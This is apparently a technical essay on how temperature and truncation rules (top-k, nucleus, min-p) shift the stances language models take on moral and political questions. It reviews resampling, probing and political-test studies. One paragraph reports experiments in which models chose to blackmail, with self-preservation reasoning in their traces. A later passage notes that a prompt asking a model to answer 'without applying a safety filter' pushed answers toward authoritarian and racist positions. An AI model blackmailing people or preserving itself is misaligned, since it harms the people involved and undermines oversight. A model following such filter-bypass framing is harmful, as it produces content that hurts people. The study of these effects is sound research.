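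In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In the 13th sentence, it began to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations with the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The model didn't write down 19 until about 20 sentences later. In this case, stating 20 didn't commit the model to that answer, and the final answer was largely settled long before the model wrote it.

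An informal experiment on a few exam questions shows a similar jump at single tokens. The chance of a correct answer rose from about 30% to about 80% when the model wrote an anatomical fact whose first word had a probability of 14%. These estimates have a typical error of about ten percentage points because each token was tested with 20 continuations. The author also picked the most interesting examples by hand, so they show that such jumps can happen but not how often.

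### Two ways to ask what a model will answer

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so other researchers interrupt the reasoning and force an immediate answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence in its answer the most. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, that increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after the boundary contained phrases of doubt and rechecking, yet the forced answer hardly changed.

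These figures probably make commitment look more sudden than it usually is, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. They also discarded traces where the model was already right without reasoning. In a further test, they altered numbers in the text after the boundary. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when 20% of the numbers were changed, but only 72% of the time when half were changed, so the later text can still affect the answer if its content changes enough.

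A forced answer shows what the model would say now, while resampling shows where the text is likely to end up. In the binary-digits problem, forced answers didn't reveal the importance of the 13th sentence, because the model had only begun the right calculation and couldn't yet state its result. Resampling is the better test of where a moral answer commits to its stance, because a model that has just finished arguing for one side might favor that side if forced to answer then, but reach a different verdict after arguing for the other.

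In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions using forced answers and probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's final choice from its internal activations. They also had another model read the reasoning and report when an answer became apparent. On the MMLU exam questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before it was apparent from the text. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at the start and never fell below that. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction did not change.

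On GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the reasoning apparently contributed to the answers. A tuned model may have a stock answer to a familiar moral question, such as whether to eat meat, which would make the question resemble an exam item that needs only recall. An unfamiliar dilemma with many details could be more like GPQA. This would fit Huang's observation that reasoning roughly halved the range of cases in which a model's verdict varied, but none of these probing experiments used open moral questions.

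An experiment in *Thought Branches* also suggests that an answer need not depend on a single decisive step. A model answered exam questions that came with a hint favouring a wrong option. The researchers selected 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, a trace that never mentioned it. They then copied longer and longer beginnings of that trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had slightly changed many choices, such as which facts the model recalled and how often it wrote "Wait". A political leaning or a phrase in the prompt could plausibly influence a moral answer in the same way.

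Of these resampling and probing experiments, only those in *Thought Branches* come close to value questions. Blackmail and whistleblowing are morally significant acts, and the résumé decisions involve fairness because the researchers varied the candidates' apparent ethnicity and gender. Even these experiments measure what the model does or recommends, rather than a stance it states. For blackmail, the researchers started from 20 traces per model, all ending in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The reason a model states for a moral choice may therefore be a poor guide to where it made the choice.

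### Predictable is not the same as committed

Continuations may largely agree because the text so far has ruled out the other stances, or because one stance was very likely from the start. In the earlier case where "Yes" has a probability of 97% and "No" has 3%, the stance meets the 95% criterion before the model has written anything, but sampling the single token "No" can still reverse it.

A stance is predictable at a given position if its share, averaged over all possible next tokens, is at least 95%. Commitment is a stricter test. A stance is committed if its share is at least 95% after each next token whose probability is above some small cutoff, say 0.1%, and this remains true at every later position. In the example, the stance is not committed at the first token because of "No", but it is committed after "Yes".

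Ville's inequality still limits how often an answer can change course, because the share of "for" doesn't drift on average. If that share is 95%, it falls to 50% or below at some point in at most 10% of continuations. If it is 99.9%, the limit is 0.2%. This holds for any model and any question, however many tokens are left, as long as the sampling settings stay the same. It doesn't hold if someone measures the shares without truncation and then switches truncation on, because removing tokens can push the share in one direction step after step.

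The distinction also affects how to read the probe results from Boppana and colleagues. In some traces, the probe had at least 90% confidence from the first step, so the answer was predictable, but other traces show that a prediction at that level can fail. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% for an option that would have been right in an older version of the language. At the 38th step, the model began discussing the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. The probes were well calibrated, so about one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence should turn out wrong.

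## What top-k, nucleus and min-p can do at a fork

Premise 4 is that a truncation rule acts on one token at a time, and only on unlikely tokens. Combined with the other premises, it would mean that a threshold can change an answer's stance only at a few forks. Arithmetic is enough to test this step, because each rule determines exactly which tokens the software may draw.

### The three rules and the reason for truncating

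Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write all truncation rules in one form. At each step, the rule picks an allowed set A of tokens. If q(v) is the probability of token v before truncation, its new probability is:

q′(v) = q(v)/Z if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

Z is the combined probability of the allowed tokens, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. The rules differ only in how they choose A:

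- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling with threshold p goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the tokens add up to at least p.
- Min-p with threshold m keeps every token v with q(v) ≥ m · q_max, where q_max is the probability of the most likely token.

In the meat example at T = 1, "There" has a probability of 66.5%, "Yes" 24.5% and "No" 9%. Top-k with k = 2 removes "No". So does a nucleus threshold of 0.9, because the first two tokens add up to 91%. Min-p with m = 0.1 keeps all three, because its cut-off is a tenth of 66.5%, or 6.65%.

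Top-k dates from 2018 and nucleus sampling from 2020. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* and recommended values of m between 0.05 and 0.1. They acknowledge that contrastive decoding (2023) had already used the same kind of relative threshold as one part of a more complicated procedure.

All three rules are meant to prevent nonsense. The training loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that then occurs, so the model learns to leave a little probability on every word. Hewitt and colleagues describe the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of human text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, and they see truncation as an attempt to undo the smoothing. Their example is a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once smoothing makes it draw a word that never followed those four in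 its training text, it has no useful statistics for the next word, and the output turns into gibberish.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that if a model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than δ, it can't overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ), because the probabilities have to sum to one. Removing every token below that threshold therefore removes every token whose true probability is zero. But this guarantee requires either a high threshold or a very accurate model. If the model sometimes gives a token half its true probability, the threshold has to be 50%. A threshold of 1% is guaranteed to work only if the model never underestimates a token by more than about 1% of its true probability.

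Thresholds also discard some tokens that do occur in real text, as Finlayson and colleagues say. An unlikely "No" on the meat question is such a token. People do give that answer, so its true probability isn't zero, and removing it doesn't correct the kind of error that truncation is meant to fix. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives a related reason for truncating, which is that low-probability tokens tend to go with gaps in the model's knowledge. That is a good reason to distrust an unlikely date or name, but a weaker one to distrust an unlikely verdict, which may be a minority opinion in the model's training text.

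Hewitt and colleagues object that nucleus sampling removes reasonable continuations. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so a threshold of 0.95 removes every other continuation, including several that are good English, such as "was". Their alternative, η-sampling, removes a token only if its probability is below both a small fixed value, around 0.0009, and a second value that depends on the entropy of the distribution. In the lopsided fork from earlier, with "Yes" at 97% and "No" at 3%, η-sampling would keep "No", so a sampler can filter out nonsense without removing a stance that has a 3% probability.

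### When the less likely token survives

Take a fork with two tokens, "Yes" and "No", where "Yes" is more likely and the logit gap is D. Suppose that the software applies the temperature first and then truncates. The two probabilities are:

q(Yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−D/T))

q(No) = 1/(1 + exp(D/T))

Top-k keeps "No" whenever k is at least 2, whatever the gap and the temperature.

Nucleus sampling keeps "No" only if "Yes" doesn't reach the threshold alone, so q(Yes) has to be below p. This means exp(−D/T) > (1 − p)/p, and taking logarithms gives the condition:

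D < T · ln(p/(1 − p))

Min-p compares the two tokens directly. Their ratio is exp(−D/T), which has to be at least m:

D ≤ T · ln(1/m)

The two conditions are the same, apart from the case of exact equality, if 1/m = p/(1 − p), or:

m = (1 − p)/p

At a two-way fork, a nucleus threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a min-p threshold of m = 0.053, and 0.9 corresponds to m = 0.111. The min-p values that Nguyen and colleagues recommend are thus close to common nucleus settings. Switching from p = 0.95 to m = 0.05 makes almost no difference, because "No" needs a probability above 5% under nucleus sampling and at least 4.8% under min-p.

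Temperature makes a much larger difference. The table shows how probable "No" must be at T = 1 to survive when the software samples at another temperature.

| Temperature | Needed with p = 0.95 | Needed with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| 0.6 | 14.6% | 21.1% |
| 0.8 | 8.7% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.2% |

At DeepSeek's reported settings, a temperature of 0.6 and p = 0.95, nucleus sampling would delete a "No" that has a 14% probability at T = 1, if the temperature is applied first. Most people wouldn't call a one-in-seven answer unlikely. Premise 4 holds for the probabilities after the temperature is applied, but those can be far from the ones the model computed.

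With more than two tokens, whether top-k keeps a token depends only on the token's rank. Min-p depends only on the gap between the token and the most likely one, so the condition above applies unchanged to any token in the vocabulary. Nucleus sampling depends on the combined probability of all higher-ranked tokens, so irrelevant tokens can keep a stance from being deleted. If "Yes" has 95.7% and "No" 4.3%, a threshold of 0.95 deletes "No". But if rare openings together have 6%, leaving "Yes" with 90% and "No" with 4%, "Yes" falls short of the threshold and "No" is kept as the next most likely token, although the ratio between the two is about the same.

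### Temperature before or after truncation

Some software truncates first and applies the temperature to the tokens that remain. The survival conditions then use the probabilities at T = 1, and T drops out:

D < ln(p/(1 − p)) for nucleus sampling

D ≤ ln(1/m) for min-p

Top-k is the same in either order, since temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

Below T = 1, truncating before applying the temperature keeps more tokens. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 90% and "No" 10% at T = 1, and we use nucleus sampling with T = 0.5 and p = 0.95. If the temperature is applied first, "Yes" rises to 98.8% and truncation removes "No". If truncation comes first, "No" survives, but the temperature then reduces it to 1.2%. The order determines whether the model can answer "No" at all, but changes the probability of that answer by only about one percentage point.

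The order matters much more above T = 1. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3, these become 34.4% and 8.1%, with the rest spread over many other tokens. Min-p, applied after the temperature, keeps only those two and rescales them to 80.9% and 19.1%. Applying the same threshold of 0.1 before the temperature would have removed "sunlight", because 1.3% is less than a tenth of 98.3%.

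Common programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after truncation. According to its documentation, vLLM, which is widely used to serve open-weight models, applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and nucleus truncation. Nguyen and colleagues report that Hugging Face Transformers, another popular library, also computes the min-p threshold after temperature. By default, llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, applies temperature last. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server* package lists the order as top-k, nucleus, min-p and finally temperature, with default values of k = 40, p = 0.95, m = 0.05 and T = 0.8.

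With these defaults, llama.cpp removes "No" from a two-way fork if its probability at T = 1 is 5% or less. With the same four settings, vLLM would remove it at probabilities up to 8.7%. A "No" with a probability of 7% would therefore appear in some llama.cpp answers but never in vLLM's. If an experiment reports the temperature and threshold but not the software, readers can't tell whether such a "No" could have been sampled.

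Studies of min-p have used both orders. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for the rule and found that its inventors truncated before applying the temperature in their first study with human raters and after applying it in their second. Schaeffer et al. also dispute the claim that min-p produces better text. In the first study's data, it beat another sampler in only one of twelve comparisons after correction for the number of tests. If the rules produce text of about the same quality, the choice between them might as well depend on how they affect minority positions.

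The order in which the truncation rules run can also matter, as Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* on samplers points out. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 92%, "No" 4.8%, and 32 other tokens 0.1% each, with p = 0.95 for nucleus sampling and m = 0.05 for min-p. If nucleus sampling comes first, it keeps "No" because "Yes" alone falls short of 95%. "No" then passes min-p because 4.8% is more than a twentieth of 92%. If min-p comes first, as in vLLM, it removes the 32 rare tokens. Rescaling then lifts "Yes" to just over 95%, so nucleus sampling removes "No". Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining truncation rules, partly because doing so rescales the probabilities twice.

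In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) regard the dependence on temperature as a flaw. They argue that temperature should only control the variety among plausible tokens, but that when it is applied before the truncation rule, as is usual, it also determines how much noise gets in. Their rule works on the raw scores, before temperature, and they prove that it keeps the same tokens at every T. Any rule has this property if the software applies it before temperature, as llama.cpp does with nucleus sampling.

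Min-k can remove a token even when it is fairly likely. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest, divides each drop between neighbours by its position in the list, and cuts at the largest result. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of about 78%, "No" 19% and the next token 3%. The score drops by 1.39 from "Yes" to "No" and by 2 from "No" to the next token. The second drop is divided by 2, giving 1, so the rule keeps only "Yes" unless there is a very steep drop further down. Ding and colleagues tested Min-k on mathematics, science questions and creative writing, where removing a second choice may well do no harm. At a fork between stances, removing "No" would eliminate a position that otherwise appears in about one answer in five.

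### An exact formula for the change in stance share

Survival conditions determine whether a token can still occur. Calculating how much a stance share changes also requires knowing what would have followed the removed tokens.

Consider the share of "for". Let V(x) be the share of continuations that end up "for" if the model finishes the text x without truncation. At the next step, the rule removes tokens with a combined probability of r(x). Let K(x) be the average share of "for" after the kept tokens, and R(x) the average after the removed ones, each weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Without truncation, the share is a mixture of the two:

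V(x) = (1 − r(x)) · K(x) + r(x) · R(x)

If the software truncates at this step only, the share becomes K(x). The change is therefore:

K(x) − V(x) = r(x) · (K(x) − R(x))

To get from one step to a whole answer, imagine switching truncation on at the first position, then at the first two, then at the first three, and so on to the end. Each switch adds a change of this form, averaged over the texts that can have arisen by then. Those texts come from truncated sampling, because truncation is already on at all the earlier positions. Everything after the current step is still untruncated, which is why V, K and R refer to untruncated continuations. Adding up the switches gives:

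share with truncation − share without = Σ E[r(x) · (K(x) − R(x))]

The sum runs over positions, and E is the average over texts x that the truncated sampler has produced up to that position. The formula is exact for any model, question and truncation rule, as long as the temperature is the same in both cases.

In the invented meat example, "against" makes up 10% of answers after "There", 4% after "Yes" and 85% after "No". A nucleus threshold of 0.9 removes "No", so r, the probability removed, is 9%. The average share of "against" after the two kept tokens is 8.4%. The overall share of "against" therefore changes by 0.09 × (8.4% − 85%), or −6.9 points, from 15.3% to 8.4%. By the same calculation, "for" rises by 3.1 points and "no commitment" by 3.9. Any truncation later in the answer adds its own term to the change.

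A step changes the share only if the rule removes some probability there and the removed tokens lead to different stances from the kept ones. The eight synonyms for "serious" from an earlier example don't change the share, because K and R are equal whichever synonyms the rule removes. If premise 3 is right, K and R are also nearly equal at almost every position after the fork.

However, nearly equal may not be good enough while the stance is still open. Suppose a rule removes all the implausible tokens, which have a combined probability of 3% per step by the earlier estimate. If the removed tokens favoured "against" by one percentage point on average, 500 steps would move the share by 500 × 0.03 × 0.01, or 15 points, though the change at each step would be too small to notice. If they favoured "against" at some steps and "for" at others, the changes would mostly cancel. The danger to the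 claim is therefore a consistent tilt, which could arise if unusual words were more common in answers that take an unusual position.

R is the quantity in the formula we know least about, because resampling studies use a 5% floor. Experiments with inserted sentences suggest that improbable tokens are weaker forks. If so, R is closer to K and truncation matters less.

### How much a single step can change

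Since K and R are both between 0% and 100%, one step can't change a share by more than r, the probability that the rule removes. The limits on r depend on the rule:

| Rule | Most probable single token it can remove | Most it can remove in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 2.4% | nearly 100% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 4.8% | nearly 100% |

Top-k can remove a token with a probability of at most 1/(k + 1), because at least k other tokens must be at least as likely. For min-p, the limit is m/(1 + m). Only nucleus sampling also limits the total probability removed. It keeps tokens with a combined probability of at least p, so it removes at most 1 − p in one step and can shift a stance share by no more than that at a single fork. At p = 0.95, the limit is five percentage points.

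Top-k and min-p have no comparable guarantee. If top-k keeps a few dozen tokens from a flat distribution, they may hold only a small part of the probability. Min-p adapts better to a flat distribution because its cut-off falls with the probability of the top token. But if one token is much more probable than each of many others, min-p removes all the others, even if their combined probability is large.

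The guarantee for nucleus sampling applies to the distribution it truncates. If the software truncates first and then raises the temperature above 1, the loss can be larger. A "No" with a probability of 3% at T = 1 would have 15% at T = 2. Truncating first at p = 0.95 removes it, so the stance loses 15 points instead of at most five. At temperatures below 1, this order doesn't increase the loss, because cooling would have made the removed tokens less likely.

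### An 80/20 fork with and without cooling

Suppose the opening token settles the stance, with "Yes" at 80% and "No" at 20%. The logit gap is ln 4, or 1.39. At T = 1, a nucleus threshold of 0.9 keeps "No" if the gap is below 2.20, so here the shares stay at 80% and 20%.

At T = 0.5 without truncation, the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the shares are about 94% and 6%. If truncation is applied after the temperature, the limit on the gap falls to 1.10, which removes "No" and makes the shares 100% and 0%.

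| Settings | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 80% | 20% |
| T = 1, p = 0.9 | 80% | 20% |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| T = 0.5, p = 0.9, temperature first | 100% | 0% |
| T = 0.5, p = 0.9, truncation first | 94.1% | 5.9% |

This supports the claim that thresholds hardly matter, at least for shares. Cooling accounts for 14 of the 20 points that "No" loses, and the threshold accounts for the other six, which is within the guaranteed limit of ten. An experiment with 100 samples per setting could easily miss a six-point difference.

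The threshold strongly affects which positions can appear at all. Someone who asks the question fifty times has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one "No" if its probability is 5.9%, but will never see one if its probability is 0%. A researcher who samples a thousand answers with both settings switched on would conclude that the model never takes the other view, although the model gives it a one-in-five chance.

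### Ten small exits

In the second case, more than one token can decide the stance. Suppose an answer opens by defending eating meat, and each of ten later sentences has a 2% chance of starting with a word like "However" that turns the answer against it for good. Without truncation, the probability that an answer never turns is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, so about 18% of answers end up opposing eating meat.

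Min-p with m = 0.05 removes every exit, because 2% is less than a twentieth of 98%, so the minority share falls from 18% to zero. A nucleus threshold of 0.95 has the same effect, even though it removes only 2% of the probability at each step, well within its 5% limit.

In the formula, the last exit contributes 2 points, because the kept token always leads to the majority stance and the removed one never does. The first exit contributes 1.7 points, because nine exits are still ahead and the kept token leads to the majority stance only 83.4% of the time. The ten contributions add up to 18.3 points, which is the full change. If each exit had a probability of 5%, a nucleus threshold of 0.95 would still remove them all, and fourteen exits would be enough for more than half of the untruncated answers to take the side that truncation makes impossible.

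This case damages the original argument the most. Every step fits premise 4, since the rule removes one unlikely token at a time. But premise 3 fails because the stance can still be reversed long after the opening, so the conclusion fails too. A resampling study with a 5% floor would find no fork anywhere in such an answer.

How realistic the example is depends on what the exits do. If "However" reversed the answer only half the time and otherwise introduced a concession, the minority share without truncation would be about 9.6%. Exits in opposite directions also offset each other. If half of the answers open with "Yes" and half with "No", and each kind has ten 2% exits to the other side, truncation stops 18% of answers from changing sides, but the split is 50/50 with or without it.

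When the opening is uneven, the exits don't cancel out. If 80% of answers open with "Yes" and 20% with "No", and both kinds have the ten exits, 69% end up on the "Yes" side without truncation. A threshold of p = 0.9 at T = 1 leaves the opening unchanged, as in the previous case, but it removes the exits and so raises the share to 80%, an effect that checking only the opening token would miss.

### A stance split over many openings

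Answers that take the same side can begin in many ways. In the third case, the majority stance has one opening, with probability 88%, and the minority stance has six, with probability 2% each, for instance "No", "Not", "Eating", "Most", "Humans" and "Personally". Each opening settles the stance, so the minority share without truncation is 12%.

Min-p with m = 0.05 has a cut-off of 4.4% here. All six minority openings fall below it, so min-p removes the minority stance entirely. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the 88% opening and adds minority openings of 2% each until the total reaches 96%, so it keeps four of the six. After rescaling, the minority share is 8/96, or 8.3%.

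If the minority had used a single opening with a probability of 12%, both rules would have kept it and left the shares unchanged. The equivalence m = (1 − p)/p therefore holds only for forks between two tokens. When a stance is split across several openings, min-p can remove it entirely where the corresponding nucleus threshold only reduces its share. Top-k with k = 40 keeps all six openings.

A loss of 12 points is modest, but it is more than twice what a nucleus threshold of 0.95 could cause in one step. It also depends on how each stance happens to be worded. Two stances with the same total probability can lose different amounts because one has a stock phrase and the other doesn't, and even different spellings or capitalizations of "No" count as separate tokens. Predicting the effect of min-p therefore requires the probability of each opening, not just the total for each stance.

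In the fourth case, one stance has a single opening token with a probability of 40%, and the other has thirty opening tokens at 2% each, for a total of 60%. Min-p with m = 0.1 sets a cut-off of 4%, which removes all thirty. The minority stance's share therefore rises from 40% to 100%.

The other settings give very different results:

| Setting at T = 1 | Stance with one opening | Stance with thirty openings |
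|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 40% | 60% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 40% | 60% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Min-p, m = 0.04 | 40% | 60% |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 100% | 0% |

For min-p, the result depends on whether the cut-off is above or below 2%. It equals 2% at m = 0.05, the lower end of the recommended range. The claim that thresholds hardly matter is false here for min-p and for top-k with a small k. It remains true for nucleus sampling, which removes at most 1 − p of the total probability, however many tokens a stance is split across.

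Each of the thirty openings is unlikely, so this case satisfies premise 4, which is about single tokens. But a stance's share depends on the summed probability of all its openings, so a rule that removes only unlikely tokens can still remove the more likely stance.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect without a threshold. At T = 0.5, the single opening in the fourth case rises from 40% to 93%, and the thirty others together fall from 60% to 7%. Greedy decoding would return the single opening's stance every time. A lower temperature can reverse which stance is more likely, even though it keeps the tokens in the same order, because it favours the stance whose probability is concentrated on one word.

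A split this lopsided is probably rare in chat models. The distribution in the fourth case is about as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues found a similar value, 12, at the start of a base model's answers, but the aligned model's value was 1.2. The third case is equivalent to a choice among 1.8 tokens, which is much closer to the aligned model's value. Neither of their figures comes from moral questions, and 1.2 is an average, so some questions could still have many openings. Such splits may also be more common in the middle of an answer, because a sentence that changes sides can begin in more ways than a verdict can.

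## What experiments with sampling settings show about stance

The arithmetic limits how much a threshold can change a stance, but only experiments can show how close real models come to those limits. Three studies vary the temperature on political questions, mostly by making the model choose an answer from a list. A fourth varies the truncation rules, but it uses mathematics and exam questions, so it measures correctness rather than stance.

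### Temperature on the Political Compass

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight chat models, four from Gemma 3 and four from Qwen 3. The test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The answers add up to two coordinates between −10 and 10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian).

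In the main experiment, the researchers calculated the average coordinates that sampling would give, without sampling any answers. They ended the prompt where the model would write the letter or number of its choice, read the raw scores of the four options at that position, and converted them into probabilities. This removes sampling error, and the researchers can use the same scores to calculate the results at any other temperature. But the model has to pick one of the four options, so a single token determines the stance by design.

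The results could still depend on the prompt, so Debevc and colleagues used 300 configurations for each model, numerical precision and political role. These varied the language (14 languages), the introduction, the instructions, and the labels and order of the options. When "Strongly Disagree" is listed first, a model that always picks the first option gets a social coordinate of +4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian. The researchers reversed the options in some configurations so that such biases would cancel out.

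Debevc and colleagues also told the models to take on political roles. Without a role, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an economic coordinate of −2.73. As a supporter of laissez-faire it reached +6.94, and as a Marxist −7.42. They call the spread between the roles' average coordinates the ideological signal. For the four largest models, this signal fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0 to 2.

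This follows from the softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities of the four options closer together, and equal probabilities put a model at the centre of the compass, so the positions of all the roles move closer together. The model's own position without a role should also approach the centre, but the signal doesn't measure this shift.

Debevc and colleagues recommend T = 1 partly because it "maximizes the recoverable ideological signal". This contradicts their finding that the signal falls steadily as temperature rises, which makes it largest at T = 0. Their better reason is that total volatility, which combines the variation between repeated answers with the variation between prompts, stayed roughly flat across temperatures. As temperature fell, less of it came from repeated answers to the same prompt and more came from small changes to the prompt.

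For example, suppose the meat question has two possible answers. At T = 1, "Yes" has a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another, and we use both wordings equally often.

| Temperature | "Yes" with the first wording | "Yes" with the second wording | Share of the variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 44.9% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 15% |
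| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Half of all answers are "Yes" at every temperature. The total variance of a yes/no outcome depends only on that overall share, so it stays constant too. This arithmetic explains at least part of why the volatility is flat. The match need not be exact for the compass, because a change of prompt can shift many answers together. Greedy decoding with only one of the wordings would hide the split.

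The curves for the Gemma models were fairly flat, while those for the Qwen models were much steeper. Gemma's option probabilities are presumably so lopsided at T = 1 that lowering the temperature hardly changes them. If so, a threshold would remove Gemma's minority answers more often than Qwen's, but those answers would have had little probability to begin with.

### What a threshold could do to a coordinate

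Debevc and colleagues didn't test any truncation rule on its own, but the earlier limits also apply to their test. Each coordinate has a range of 20 points. At T = 1, a nucleus threshold of 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability at each answer. If nearly all the probability is on the four options, this can move a coordinate by at most 5% of its range, or one point. The real shift is probably much smaller, because a full one-point shift would require the kept options to be at one extreme and the removed options at the other on every statement.

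Min-p with m = 0.05 can remove three of the four options if each is just under a twentieth as likely as the top one. Together, those three can hold up to 13% of the probability, which gives a limit of 2.6 points. Top-k with k = 40 removes an option only if at least 40 other tokens are more likely.

Changes to the prompt had similar or larger effects. Switching the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In a chat version of the test, an introduction telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved the social coordinate 0.59 to 3.12 points towards authoritarian across the 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Average agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on a scale that spans three steps. Debevc and colleagues chose that statement after seeing the results, so the 1.32 figure deserves less weight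 than the overall shift.

A model's coordinate can change without its stance changing, because the coordinate combines the direction of an answer with its strength. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to be a centrist, its most likely answer was a "strong" one on 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%. But the share of answers pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. On the social statements, the libertarian share went from 70% to 71%. Most of the model's apparent moderation came from replacing "Strongly Agree" with "Agree", or "Strongly Disagree" with "Disagree".

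A coordinate near zero can also mean that the model isn't responding to the content. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre, but its most likely answers pointed left or libertarian exactly as often as chance predicts.

### Writing an answer before choosing

In the English-only chat version, the model first wrote an answer in its own words. The researchers then asked the same model which of the four options matched that answer. When the answer stated an explicit position and both stages were unambiguous, the chosen option agreed with that position 95% of the time, though only 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model.

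In ordinary chat mode, the coordinates were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than in the direct test. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the comparison uses only 12 matching prompts per model. The abstract's claim that writing first systematically alters the coordinates is stronger than this comparison supports. With Qwen's reasoning mode on, the coordinates were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than in the direct test.

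A larger comparison covers Qwen with and without reasoning. Reasoning moved the economic coordinate left by 0.33 points and roughly halved the area over which results from different prompts were scattered. Debevc and colleagues used the recommended settings for each mode, so the temperature and nucleus threshold also differed. They point out that the design therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of these settings, so the narrower scatter may not mean that the model commits more firmly after reasoning. No other part of their study varies a truncation threshold, so the threshold's own effect can't be isolated either.

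### Trump, Biden and the digit 7

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with 1,000 independent queries at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.5. One prompt asked for a random digit, and the other was "Randomly choose: Trump or Biden". At T = 0, the digit was always 7. At T = 1.5, it was still 7 about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a fair draw. The model chose Biden almost exclusively at T = 0 and more than half the time at T = 1.5. They conclude that a higher temperature reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

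Temperature doesn't change which of the two candidates is more likely, so any model that preferred Biden, even slightly, would have produced this result.

The digits are a better test. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time at a default temperature of 0.7. Given that figure, the softmax formula predicts that 7 would make up between about 31% and 60% of answers at T = 1.5, depending on how the other nine digits divide the remaining 30%. The observed share, 40%, is within that range.

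Vo and colleagues didn't vary truncation, but their digit results suggest it could matter a lot when the alternatives are split. Suppose the other nine digits share the remaining 30% equally, at 3.3% each. Min-p with m = 0.05 would cut every digit below 3.5%, which removes all nine, so the model would always answer 7. A nucleus threshold of 0.95 would keep eight of them and raise the share of 7 only to about 72%.

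Neither prompt asks for an opinion. The researchers came closer to asking for one in another question, which invited the model to vote in an imagined 2024 election, again between Trump and Biden. In separate queries, GPT-4o mostly chose Biden for both the vote and the random pick. When the researchers repeated each question 30 times within one conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers, the random picks evened out to about 50%, but the model still voted for Biden almost every time.

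Vo and colleagues interpret the steady votes as a sign of a genuine preference, though a model with its earlier votes in context may just be staying consistent with them. Either way, the same skewed share in separate runs went with very different behaviour in conversation. They varied the temperature only for the random picks, so their study doesn't show how it affects the votes.

### Partisan statements at two temperatures

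An older study, *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024), tested statements that do express political positions. The researchers asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with six statements typical of Democrats and six typical of Republicans, on subjects such as abortion, marijuana and the regulation of corporations. The model chose one of six answers, which the researchers scored from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They ran each statement 100 times at T = 1 in the main experiment and later repeated the experiment at T = 0.

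| GPT-4o's average score | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Democratic statements | +2.43 | +2.43 |
| Agreement with Republican statements | −1.50 | −1.53 |
| Change in the Democratic score when told "You are a Republican" | −2.98 | −2.97 |
| Change in the Republican score when told "You are a Republican" | +2.35 | +2.43 |

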